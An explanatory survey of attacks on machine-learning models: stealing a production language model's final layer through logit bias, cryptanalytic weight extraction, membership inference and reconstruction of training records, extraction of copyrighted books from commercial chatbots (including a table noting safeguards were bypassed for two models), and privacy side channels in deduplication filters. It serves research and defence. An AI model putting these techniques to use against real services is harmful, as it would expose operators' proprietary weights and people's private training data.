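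Logit bias leaks the logits even when the interface returns no logprobs. The attacker searches for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token, and each query halves the range of possible values. One of the podcast's hosts compared this to the padding attack on CBC encryption because the model also serves as an oracle. An answer that names one token out of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and Carlini and colleagues used that limit to estimate the fewest queries any such attack could need. Their best attack without logprobs used 3.7 queries per logit, within about a factor of two of the estimated minimum. With the top five logprobs, they needed a quarter of a query per logit.

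### What the attack recovered

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models and confirmed that the widths were right.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | secret | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | secret | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

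The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. They compared the results with the true weights, allowing for the unknown matrix G, and found typical errors of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. They did not extract the layers of the other three models, in order to protect the weights. Their widely quoted estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the "instruct" version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

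Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They took this as an overestimate of the model's width, since corrupted outputs can only add directions, and guessed 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two. Known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they guessed a similar size for gpt-3.5-turbo, or more if it uses only some of its parameters for each token. OpenAI asked Carlini's group not to publish its own figure, so outsiders can't check the guess against it.

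### The repair

A blog post by Carlini's group, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The group had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when it realised the attack would work on commercial interfaces. It built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the group then published. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

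Google and OpenAI limited customers' ability to use logit bias and logprobs in the same query. This preserved both features for most customers, but the attack was still possible, only more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough full outputs from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $500 with logprobs and $16,000 without them. Carlini and colleagues estimated a tenfold difference. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how an attacker could also use the two features in separate queries, reading the top token's logprob from one and then finding any other token's logprob by adjusting that token's bias in later ones. OpenAI's interface still offered both features at that time.

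Operators could instead add random noise to the logits, though this would somewhat lower the quality of the output. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) tested this on a toy model of width 64. The noise protected the last layer much better than the width. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the width was still visible when the noise was as large as the logits.

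Removing logit bias altogether is a stronger repair. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had done this and returned a logprob only for the token the model output. Ellis and colleagues found that even these logprobs reveal something about the model's width. They sent unusual prompts after which no single token was very likely, and sampled each prompt up to a million times to get many different tokens. They then kept the tokens that had appeared under most of the prompts and analysed their logprobs much as the 2024 attack did.

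On 32 open models, the average error in the width was 23%. The method found the exact width of four models and came within 10% for twelve, but was off by 49% to 64% on the hardest ones. It needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, typically around 400 billion per model. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $400,000, compared with the $200 to $800 that Carlini's group spent on GPT-3.5-turbo. So the repair has not hidden the width completely, but few attackers would pay that much for a rough estimate.

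Ellis and colleagues also used a much cheaper side channel. The time a model takes to process a long prompt grows with its width and number of layers. Using timings from about 10 million tokens, they estimated the number of layers and total parameters of models above 3 billion parameters, with an average error of about 50%. They calibrated the method on open models on their own servers, and a commercial service with unknown hardware would be harder to time.

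Where logit bias remains available, it leaks slightly more than the 2024 papers assumed. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so those papers treated this shared offset as impossible to recover. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers it from rounding errors. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, in the same way that a calculator that keeps three digits works in steps of 0.01 just below 10 and 0.1 just above it.

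Suppose tokens A and B have logits 9.50 and 9.40 in one case, and 9.00 and 8.90 in another. The gap is 0.10 both times, so the probabilities are identical. The attacker adds 0.50 to A and 0.63 to B. In the first case, A becomes 10.0 and B becomes 10.03, which the calculator rounds to 10.0. If the system breaks ties in A's favour, it chooses A. In the second case, the totals are 9.50 and 9.53, so it chooses B. The attacker can therefore tell from the chosen token which pair of logits the model had.

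Chen and Gong needed at most 52 queries to recover two logits exactly when the range of the logits was known, and their method worked on three widely used serving programs. The leak reveals only one extra number per prompt, and an operator can remove it by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. But the earlier reasoning was correct only for exact arithmetic, which no deployed model uses.

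### Recovering small networks neuron by neuron

An older line of research tries to recover every weight in a network by treating the network like a cipher. Its best-known example is the 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov.

The networks they attacked use a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, so it is either active or silent. Take a network with one neuron:

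f(x₁, x₂) = 5 × max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1)

Where the neuron is inactive, changing the inputs slightly does not change the output. Where it is active, the output rises by 10 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 15 for each unit of x₂. The attacker finds a point on the border between the two regions and measures these slopes on either side. The difference, (10, −15), is a multiple of the neuron's secret weights, (2, −3). In a larger network, the other neurons contribute the same slopes on both sides, so those slopes cancel out in the difference. After recovering one layer, the attacker can work on the next.

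The method needs 64-bit inputs and outputs and a small network that uses ReLU. Carlini says on the podcast that rounding errors stopped the attack at about eight layers. The original attack also became exponentially slower as layers got wider, but the cryptographer Adi Shamir and others later found a faster version. Carlini and colleagues explained in 2024 why these attacks didn't work on commercial language models. Users send such models tokens, not arbitrary numbers, so they can't make the tiny input changes that the attacks need. The models are also far larger, return less precise outputs, and contain components that the attacks couldn't handle.

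Researchers have since relaxed many of these conditions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) deals with networks that return only a label. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image networks whose layout the attacker doesn't know. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) attacks TraintoDefend, which its designers had described as the first defence against this kind of extraction. Numerical precision and model size remained obstacles for much of this work. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out the fast ReLU attacks for the larger image models it examines, partly because those models compute in 16 bits.

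In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong extracted a complete transformer block in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, the biggest step towards extracting language models. Large language models consist mostly of a stack of these blocks. Each contains an attention stage, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. An attacker who sees only the block's final output has trouble separating the two.

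Zheng and colleagues used specially chosen inputs to separate the attention stage from the feed-forward network. If the last vector in the input is zero, attention gives every token equal weight, and most of the unknowns in that stage drop out. From such inputs they worked out the combined effect of attention's separate parts, called heads, and then the feed-forward network. They then recovered the individual heads and finally adjusted all their estimates together to match the block's outputs.

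The largest block tested had just over a million parameters. The attack took between a quarter and half a query per parameter, with each answer containing 256 numbers. When the target computed in 16 bits, the copy's outputs on new inputs were within 1% of the original's. The attack also worked with SwiGLU, a smoother function that many modern language models use in place of ReLU. Such attacks therefore no longer require the target to use 64-bit precision or ReLU.

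The attacker's access is still unrealistic. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the block's layout, can feed it any vectors up to a certain size, and sees its output directly. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), which covers only the feed-forward part, notes that in a real service, earlier layers compute a block's input vectors and later layers transform its output. The blocks in the experiments were also synthetic and small. By the formula that Ellis and colleagues use for model sizes, one block of Llama 3 8B has about 218 million parameters, roughly 200 times as many as the largest block that Zheng and colleagues extracted.

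### What an attacker could do with the final layer

Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer. They suggested knowing the layer might improve other attacks on the same model or reveal how a company fine-tunes its models for customers, but they tested neither idea.

Finlayson and colleagues identified a more definite use. An attacker who has the relations between logits can measure a few thousand of them and calculate the rest, just as the toy attacker can calculate C and D from A and B. They estimated that this reduces the number of queries needed for each further full output from about 25,000 to 800. Full outputs help an attacker who wants to train a copy of the model or reconstruct the hidden instructions in its prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion* reconstructs prompts using as many logprobs per token as the model has dimensions. The final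 layer could therefore help an attacker obtain confidential information from an operator's prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues still thought that the benefits outweighed the harm, and they saw no need for companies to change their interfaces. They reasoned that copying and prompt recovery were already possible and the layer only made them cheaper. The relations between logits also differ between models, even between successive training checkpoints, so customers can use them to check which model a company is really running and whether it has changed. Their conclusion seems reasonable for the width and the layer alone, but they gave little weight to the saving in queries, which could make an attack practical for someone with a limited budget.

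### Whether anyone could reach the rest of the model

Carlini's group says in the blog post that the attack could "probably not" extend to the entire model, or at least not directly. The SVD works because the final layer is a plain multiplication. Carlini explains on the podcast that with a single such layer, an attacker can average out the rounding errors. The layers beneath contain non-linear functions, and just one of these breaks the method.

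Even the final layer is hard to determine more exactly. Modern models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid would determine the unknown matrix G up to a rotation and halve the number of missing values. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) did this for a model of width 64. But the computation grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model of width 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much.

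Khilar argues that the barrier below the final layer is more fundamental, because the outputs don't contain the missing information. In one toy example, an attacker could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in part of the layer beneath without altering any output. The example depends on inputs that use only 8 of 64 possible directions, so most of the weights have no effect. This barrier helps an operator keep the exact weights secret, but it does little to stop rivals from running an equivalent model, because they don't need weights that never affect the output.

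The work of Zheng and colleagues also weakens the argument from non-linearity, since they recovered a transformer block even though it is full of non-linear functions. The obstacle for outsiders is that they don't control the block's inputs. The final-layer attack gives them part of the access that Zheng and colleagues assumed. Once attackers have the final layer, they can work backwards from the logits to the hidden vector for any prompt, up to the unknown matrix G, and that vector is the scaled output of the last block. But they still can't choose, or even see, the vectors that go into the block. They can only choose text, which passes through dozens of unknown blocks first. Zheng and colleagues mention a method from November 2026 that recovers several layers at once, but it also needs direct numerical access and has worked only on small synthetic models.

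An attacker who can only send text to a commercial model can still realistically do no more than recover its final layer if the interface offers logit bias, or roughly estimate its size if it doesn't. The 2024 judgement holds, but it now depends more on the interface than on the mathematics. It would not apply if an operator let outsiders feed vectors directly into a model's inner layers, for instance by splitting the model between its own servers and a customer's.

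## Leaks about training data

A model's outputs depend on its training records, so they can reveal something about those records. The smallest leak is one bit, which tells an attacker whether a given record was in the training data. That bit can do harm by itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was included also learns the diagnosis. An attacker who can get a yes-or-no answer about any record can also keep proposing records until the answer is yes. How much the attacker recovers this way depends mostly on how often the answers are wrong.

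### Comparing models with and without a record

Membership inference is the one-bit question of whether a particular record was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must guess which kind of record it received.

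The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct answer for a record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that any record with a low loss was one of them. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The guesses were right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attack was most confident of membership. Some images are so easy that any decent model has a low loss on them, whether or not it was trained on them.

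The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models that resemble the target, some with the record in their training data and some without it. Each reference model gives a score for the record. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it, then compares how well each curve explains the target's score:

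Λ = p(score | trained with the record) / p(score | trained without it)

A high ratio is evidence that the example was in the training data. For a classifier, the score is usually ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose that, for one photo, the reference models trained without it average a score of 1 and those trained with it average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives the correct label a probability of 97%, its score is about 3.5 and the ratio is about 19. For an easier photo, both groups might average 4 with the same standard deviation, and the same score would give a ratio of 1, which isn't evidence either way.

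LiRA, an attack that infers whether a record was in a model's training data, identified about ten times as many members of the training set as earlier attacks did at low false-positive rates. When members are rare, a low false-positive rate keeps false alarms from outnumbering correct identifications. Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy also hides the worst cases. In their example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each person, but the second attack is practically useless.

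LiRA's effectiveness depends heavily on how the developer trained the target model. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) gave the attacker 256 reference models and varied the training of the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 93.6% | 10.3% |
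| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

A model overfits when it fits its training records much more closely than new ones. The measures against overfitting, which included randomly distorting the images during training, made the classifier slightly more accurate and reduced how much it leaked about its training data.

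These figures still favour the attacker, because they use a threshold set with the target's own scores on known members. A real attacker has to set it from the reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez did this for the second classifier, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. When 1 record in 100 was a member, 67% of the flagged records were members on average, but this varied widely between targets.

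A stronger attack than LiRA already exists, although Jebreel and Sánchez treat LiRA as a near upper limit on what an outside attacker could learn. LiRA judges each record separately. The attack in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) first accepts the records that are most clearly members, then trains new reference models that include them and uses these models to test the rest. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it identified more than five times as many members as LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The attacker needs the list of records before training the reference models. An auditor or a rival with an overlapping database would have such a list.

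Secure research centres use membership tests to check models trained on confidential records before releasing them, but the main practical obstacle is the cost of training reference models. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) notes that one such test, LiRA, typically needs dozens of reference models, which is prohibitively expensive when many models are waiting for release. For a large language model, training even one reference model may be too expensive.

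### Membership tests on language models

Most researchers who studied language models therefore used tests that need less computation and use only the probabilities the target model gives to a document's tokens. Several reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a random document from the training data gets a higher score than a random document from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

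Many of these results came from flawed comparisons. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark whose members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members were articles from 2023 onwards. A classifier that only counted words, without access to a language model, identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. A test could therefore succeed on this benchmark just by recognising an article's age.

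Wang and colleagues built a fairer comparison from open models whose developers publish the order of the training data. They took a partly trained model and compared text it had already been trained on with text that came later in the shuffled order. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six published tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

This could mean that language models leak little about membership or that the tests were too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) resolved this for smaller models by using a strong attack, LiRA. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million examples from the C4 web text dataset. When each target model made one pass over a standard amount of data, LiRA reached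 an AUC of 0.699 on the 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 on the largest. The weaker tests had therefore missed a real but modest leak. Repeating data increased the leak. For a 44-million-parameter model, making two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, a model with a more realistic training history. This open model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on a final 50 billion. They reran that final stage with small changes. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and added one randomly chosen document from each pair to the training data. The developer's release, trained without those documents, served as an almost perfect reference model.

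The table gives results for 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once. The last column shows how many matched pairs an accuser would need for an 80% chance of showing that a collection was in the training data.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best result) | 0.566 | not given |
| Published model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model retrained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
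| Same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the best reference, the main test caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A refined score that allows for random variation within each document raised this to 8.8%. If 1 in 500 tested documents were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the main test would be false alarms. A person with one document therefore usually could not prove that a company used it, but a publisher with dozens of articles might be able to.

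The publisher would also need similar documents that were certainly not in the training data. Banaei and colleagues found that training a model on some scientific papers also made papers outside the training data more predictable. This general effect, 0.042 on their scale, was larger than the 0.023 effect of training on the paper itself. Without matched documents, the publisher could easily mistake the general effect for evidence that the model had trained on its documents.

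Some kinds of data are much more exposed. With a threshold set specially for short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, Banaei and colleagues caught 52% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often its own confidential documents, can leak more still. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports an attack that caught 66.3% of members at the same rate on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier attack. The attack concentrates on tokens the model predicts wrongly, where an unexpectedly high probability for the right token suggests memorisation. It needs no new reference models, so it takes little compute.

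All these tests need the probabilities of the tokens in the attacker's document. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of commercial interfaces, reports that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 and Anthropic's interface return no token probabilities, while Google's Gemini returns the top 20. An outsider cannot run the tests directly on a service that withholds the probabilities, although attacks like those on logit bias can sometimes recover them. Planting examples in the training data would make the tests stronger, but none of these attackers could do that.

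### From a yes-or-no answer to the records

Reconstruction means recovering the training records themselves. An attacker can do this by guessing records and checking each guess with a membership test. Suppose a bank trains a model on customer records, and an attacker knows everything in one customer's record except a four-digit PIN. The attacker can test all 10,000 possible versions of the record. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the test would flag about 100 wrong versions, and it might miss the right one.

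In *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, Levi and Dagan (2026) proved how good a test must be for this method to recover many records with no false ones. Their game has n training records and a small allowed chance of failure, δ, which is unrelated to the δ of differential privacy.

1. The attacker designs a family of data distributions, each identified by a parameter θ.
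2. Chance picks θ and reveals it to the attacker, who draws a list of N = n²/δ candidate records from that distribution.
3. The learner receives n records drawn at random from the list and trains a model on them.
4. The attacker receives the model, runs a membership test on every candidate, and keeps the ones that the test flags.

The theorem requires the test to flag, on average, at least a fraction q of the n training records (its recall). The test's false-positive rate must be no more than about δ²/n² for every candidate outside the training set, and δ must be much smaller than q. The attacker then recovers about qn records on average and, with probability of about 1 − δ, keeps no false ones.

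The proof is short. Take n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a recall of 5%, and ignore constant factors.

1. The list has 1,000² / 0.01 = 100 million candidates.
2. A list this long makes it unlikely that the learner receives the same candidate twice. The chance that all n draws differ is at least (1 − n/N)^n, which is at least 1 − n²/N = 1 − δ, or 99%. Each flagged training record is then a separate recovered record.
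3. The required false-positive rate is 0.01² / 1,000², or 1 in 10 billion. Over 100 million candidates, the chance of even one false hit is at most 100 million × 1 in 10 billion, or 1%.
4. The attacker tests all 100 million candidates and keeps those that the test flags.
5. On average the test flags 5% of the 1,000 training records, which is 50. Steps 2 and 3 can go wrong at most 2% of the time in total. Even if every such failure cost the attacker all 1,000 records, the average would fall by only 20.

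The attacker therefore recovers about 50 records, and the proof guarantees an average of at least 30. The last step also shows why δ must be much smaller than the recall. With a recall of 2%, the test would flag 20 training records on average, and subtracting 20 would leave no guarantee.

The method depends on the low false-positive rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same test would produce about 100,000 false hits alongside the 50 real records. Even at 1 in 100,000, the lowest rate in the LiRA experiments above, it would produce about 1,000 false hits. None of the language-model experiments described here comes close to showing a rate of 1 in 10 billion. Checking that rate directly would require billions of non-members, and Banaei and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 in their main comparison.

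The game also gives the attacker unusual advantages. The attacker designs the data distribution, knows its parameter, and has a list that is certain to contain every training record. Nobody has such a list for private letters or medical notes. But one is easy to make when only a small part of a record is unknown, as with the PIN, and a much less accurate test is then enough. With 10,000 possible versions of the record, a false-positive rate of 1 in a million keeps the chance of any false hit to about 1%. The method therefore seems most dangerous for short secrets inside records that the attacker mostly knows.

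### Reconstruction when the list is too long

Testing every candidate is impossible when there are far too many possible records. Levi and Dagan avoided this problem in stochastic convex optimisation, a simplified theory of learning. The learner chooses parameters to make an average loss as small as possible, and the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any minimum the learner finds is the lowest one. In their version, each record is a long list of d numbers that differ only in sign, and the task amounts to estimating the records' average.

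The possible records are sorted into n²/δ categories. Each category divides the d positions into blocks, in which all the numbers have the same sign, and a few other positions, whose signs the attacker fixes in advance. A category with 20 blocks would contain about a million records, and each extra block doubles that number.

Most training records leave a trace in the learned parameters. To read it, the attacker computes a weighted sum of the parameters in each block and uses the sign of the sum as the sign for that block. This produces one candidate for the whole category, which the attacker checks with a membership test. The number of tests depends on the number of categories, so the attacker doesn't have to list the records inside them.

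Attias and others showed in 2024 that a learner in this setting must leak membership on some data distribution if it is accurate on all of them. Levi and Dagan use this result to prove a similar one for reconstruction. A learner without privacy protection needs a number of records proportional to 1/ε², where ε is its permitted error. For every learner that is accurate on all distributions with about that many records, there is a distribution on which an attacker can recover a constant fraction of the training records in a practical number of steps. Switching to another training algorithm that is as accurate with that many records therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

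The theorem concerns the worst possible data, so it doesn't show that any particular hospital's model is vulnerable. The attacker still chooses the distribution to suit the learner, though samples from the distribution can replace exact knowledge of its parameter. The proof also requires d, the number of values in each record, to be at least on the order of n⁸, where n is the number of training records. With 1,000 records, each would need more than 10²⁴ values. The proof also assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. The theorem limits what a designer can promise about all possible data, but it doesn't give an attacker a method to use on today's models.

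### Text that a model repeats word for word

An attacker can sometimes get a language model to reproduce training text without having a list of candidate passages. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. An attacker using this method needs to know only how the passage begins.

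A model's output can match its training data without memorisation, because some text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written later. When asked for 10 tokens, the model correctly completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and at most 0.04%. Long matches are therefore good evidence of memorisation, but they were rare in this test.

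Well-known books can be far more exposed. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on four books in its training data. They compared each book with a newer one by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any original passage in the newer book. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

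An attacker could obtain much less than that. With up to 100,000 attempts at each passage, they would extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can still count as memorised, but producing it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

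A model can also reveal that a record was in its training data when extracting the record's text is impractical. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 examples that LiRA, a membership inference attack, rated most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 of them were. They then tried to extract those examples. The easiest one to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An analyst therefore can't infer from a successful membership test that the model will reproduce the record, or from a failed extraction that an attacker can't detect membership.

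Commercial models have filters and training meant to stop them from reproducing protected text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered almost word for word.

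| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it refused to continue after the first chapter |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. They are also an extreme case, since Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. They notified the companies in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended that December.

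The attack used only ordinary text replies, so withholding token probabilities does not stop it, though doing so blocks most membership tests. But a famous novel probably appears many times in a web-scale dataset, in whole or in quotation, so there is little reason to expect the same result for a private letter that appeared once.

### What deduplication and differential privacy prevent

Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by inserting some scientific papers into the training data more than once. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected 6% of papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The figures are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs, but the trend is clear. Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, should greatly reduce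 the risk for heavily copied documents.

Deduplication does not prevent leaks from the remaining copy, and it misses secrets repeated in documents that otherwise differ. To check that their documents were new to the model, Banaei and colleagues had to search 8.3 tebibytes (about 9 trillion bytes) of training data for shared passages of at least 40 words. That search could have missed shorter or heavily reworded overlaps. A search like this would also miss a phone number that appears in fifty different emails. Deduplication also takes computing power, changes the mix of text that the model learns from, and can create leaks of its own.

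Operators can't count on later training to erase the traces. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted in the first sixth of the final stage had at most 21% of their peak effect left when that stage ended. But the further training that turns the model into a chat assistant preserved 89% of the average effect.

Differential privacy protects against all these attacks, and future ones, because it limits how far a test's recall can exceed its false-positive rate. Levi and Dagan's method needs recall to be far higher than the false-positive rate. In the worked example, a recall of 5% with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10 billion is a ratio of 500 million, which is possible only if the privacy parameter ε is at least about 20. At ε = 8, a test that found the 50 records would also produce at least 1,700 false hits.

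A weak privacy guarantee can still prevent mass reconstruction when the attacker must choose from a long list of possible values. It protects a short secret, such as a four-digit PIN, much less. At ε = 8, an attacker's confidence in a guess can still rise from 1 in 10,000 to 23%.

Private training lowers accuracy, as on CIFAR-10, or requires more data. Levi and Dagan note that in stochastic convex optimisation, private learners need more training records as the records get longer, while ordinary learners do not. They also note that in language data, private information may not fit neatly into separate records. A guarantee that covers single documents gives weaker protection to a secret that appears in several, so removing the extra copies first would make the guarantee more useful.

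An operator who can't accept this tradeoff can still take measures against overfitting. Those that Jebreel and Sánchez tested reduced accuracy little or not at all and cut LiRA's success severalfold. But the measures offer no guarantee, and Jebreel and Sánchez did not test them against the stronger attack that Du and colleagues built.

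## Leaks from filters and other components around the model

Deduplication and differential privacy each reduce what a model leaks about its training data, but deduplicating before differentially private training can void the privacy guarantee. The guarantee is proved only for the training step, and the filter that removes duplicates can itself leak information. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, found leaks of this kind in four places around a model. In each place, how the system treats one person's data depends on someone else's data. An attacker can therefore supply their own data, observe how the system treats it, and learn about the other person's.

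| Component | What the attacker observes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Whether a planted record survived | Whether a similar record was in the data |
| Preprocessing | Whether a string is a single token | Whether the string was common in the training text |
| Output filter | Whether the system blocks a passage | Whether the passage is on the filter's list |
| Query filter | Whether the system rejects a query | Whether someone sent a similar query before |

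Debenedetti and colleagues call such a component a privacy side channel if it reveals much more than the model alone would. They assumed that an attacker can send queries and read the replies but cannot see the weights. They also assumed that the attacker knows how the filters work, which is often realistic because many developers use the same few open-source tools.

### Planted records that disappear

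Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photo of a frog is in a training set. The attacker plants a copy labeled "truck". If the original is in the set, the filter finds two identical images and deletes both, so the model never learns the false label. If the original is absent, the planted copy stays and the model learns to call the photo a truck. Models rarely make mistakes on their own training records, so any answer other than "truck" is strong evidence that the original was in the set.

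Some filters keep one copy instead of deleting both, so the planted copy survives half the time even when the original is present. The attacker can get around this if the filter also removes near-duplicates. The filter in the experiments treated two images as duplicates if their similarity score was at least 0.9 out of 1. An attacker can make eight altered images that each score 0.9 against the target but only 0.9², or 0.81, against one another. All eight stay if the target is absent, but if it is present, the filter groups them with it and keeps only one image.

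Debenedetti and colleagues tested 250 target images on classifiers trained on half of CIFAR-10 plus the planted images. The table compares how many members their attack and LiRA, the standard membership attack, identified at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| What the filter does | Planted images per target | Members caught | Members caught by LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes all copies | 1 | 98.0% | 2.7% |
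| Keeps one of several exact copies | 1 | 40.9% | 2.7% |
| Keeps one of several near-duplicates | 8 | 90.4% | 2.9% |

Without deduplication, the best earlier attack with planted images caught 6.3%.

The attacker must already have the target photo and be able to plant a mislabelled copy in the training data. That is plausible for data scraped from the web but much less so for a hospital's own records. Planting one exact copy requires little knowledge of the filter. The eight-image version requires more, because a guessed threshold of 0.9 works only if the real one is between 0.81 and 0.9. The classifiers also made 100 passes over their data, which gave them many chances to memorise the planted images. A large language model that makes a single pass would probably memorise planted data less strongly.

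A version for text can recover a missing word, such as the diagnosis on a medical form whose other wording the attacker knows. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker plants overlapping pieces of the completed form between two marker phrases. If the diagnosis is right, the filter cuts out those pieces because they also appear in the real form, and the two markers end up side by side. The attacker then checks which pair of markers the trained model predicts best.

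Filters against sabotage create similar dependencies. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. A defence called FoolsGold gives less weight to devices with similar updates, because one attacker may be running several of them. An attacker can join with data that resembles a target user's, and if the model fails to improve on that data, the target is probably taking part. With five simulated users and a face-recognition model, Debenedetti and colleagues' attack was right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that didn't use the filter.

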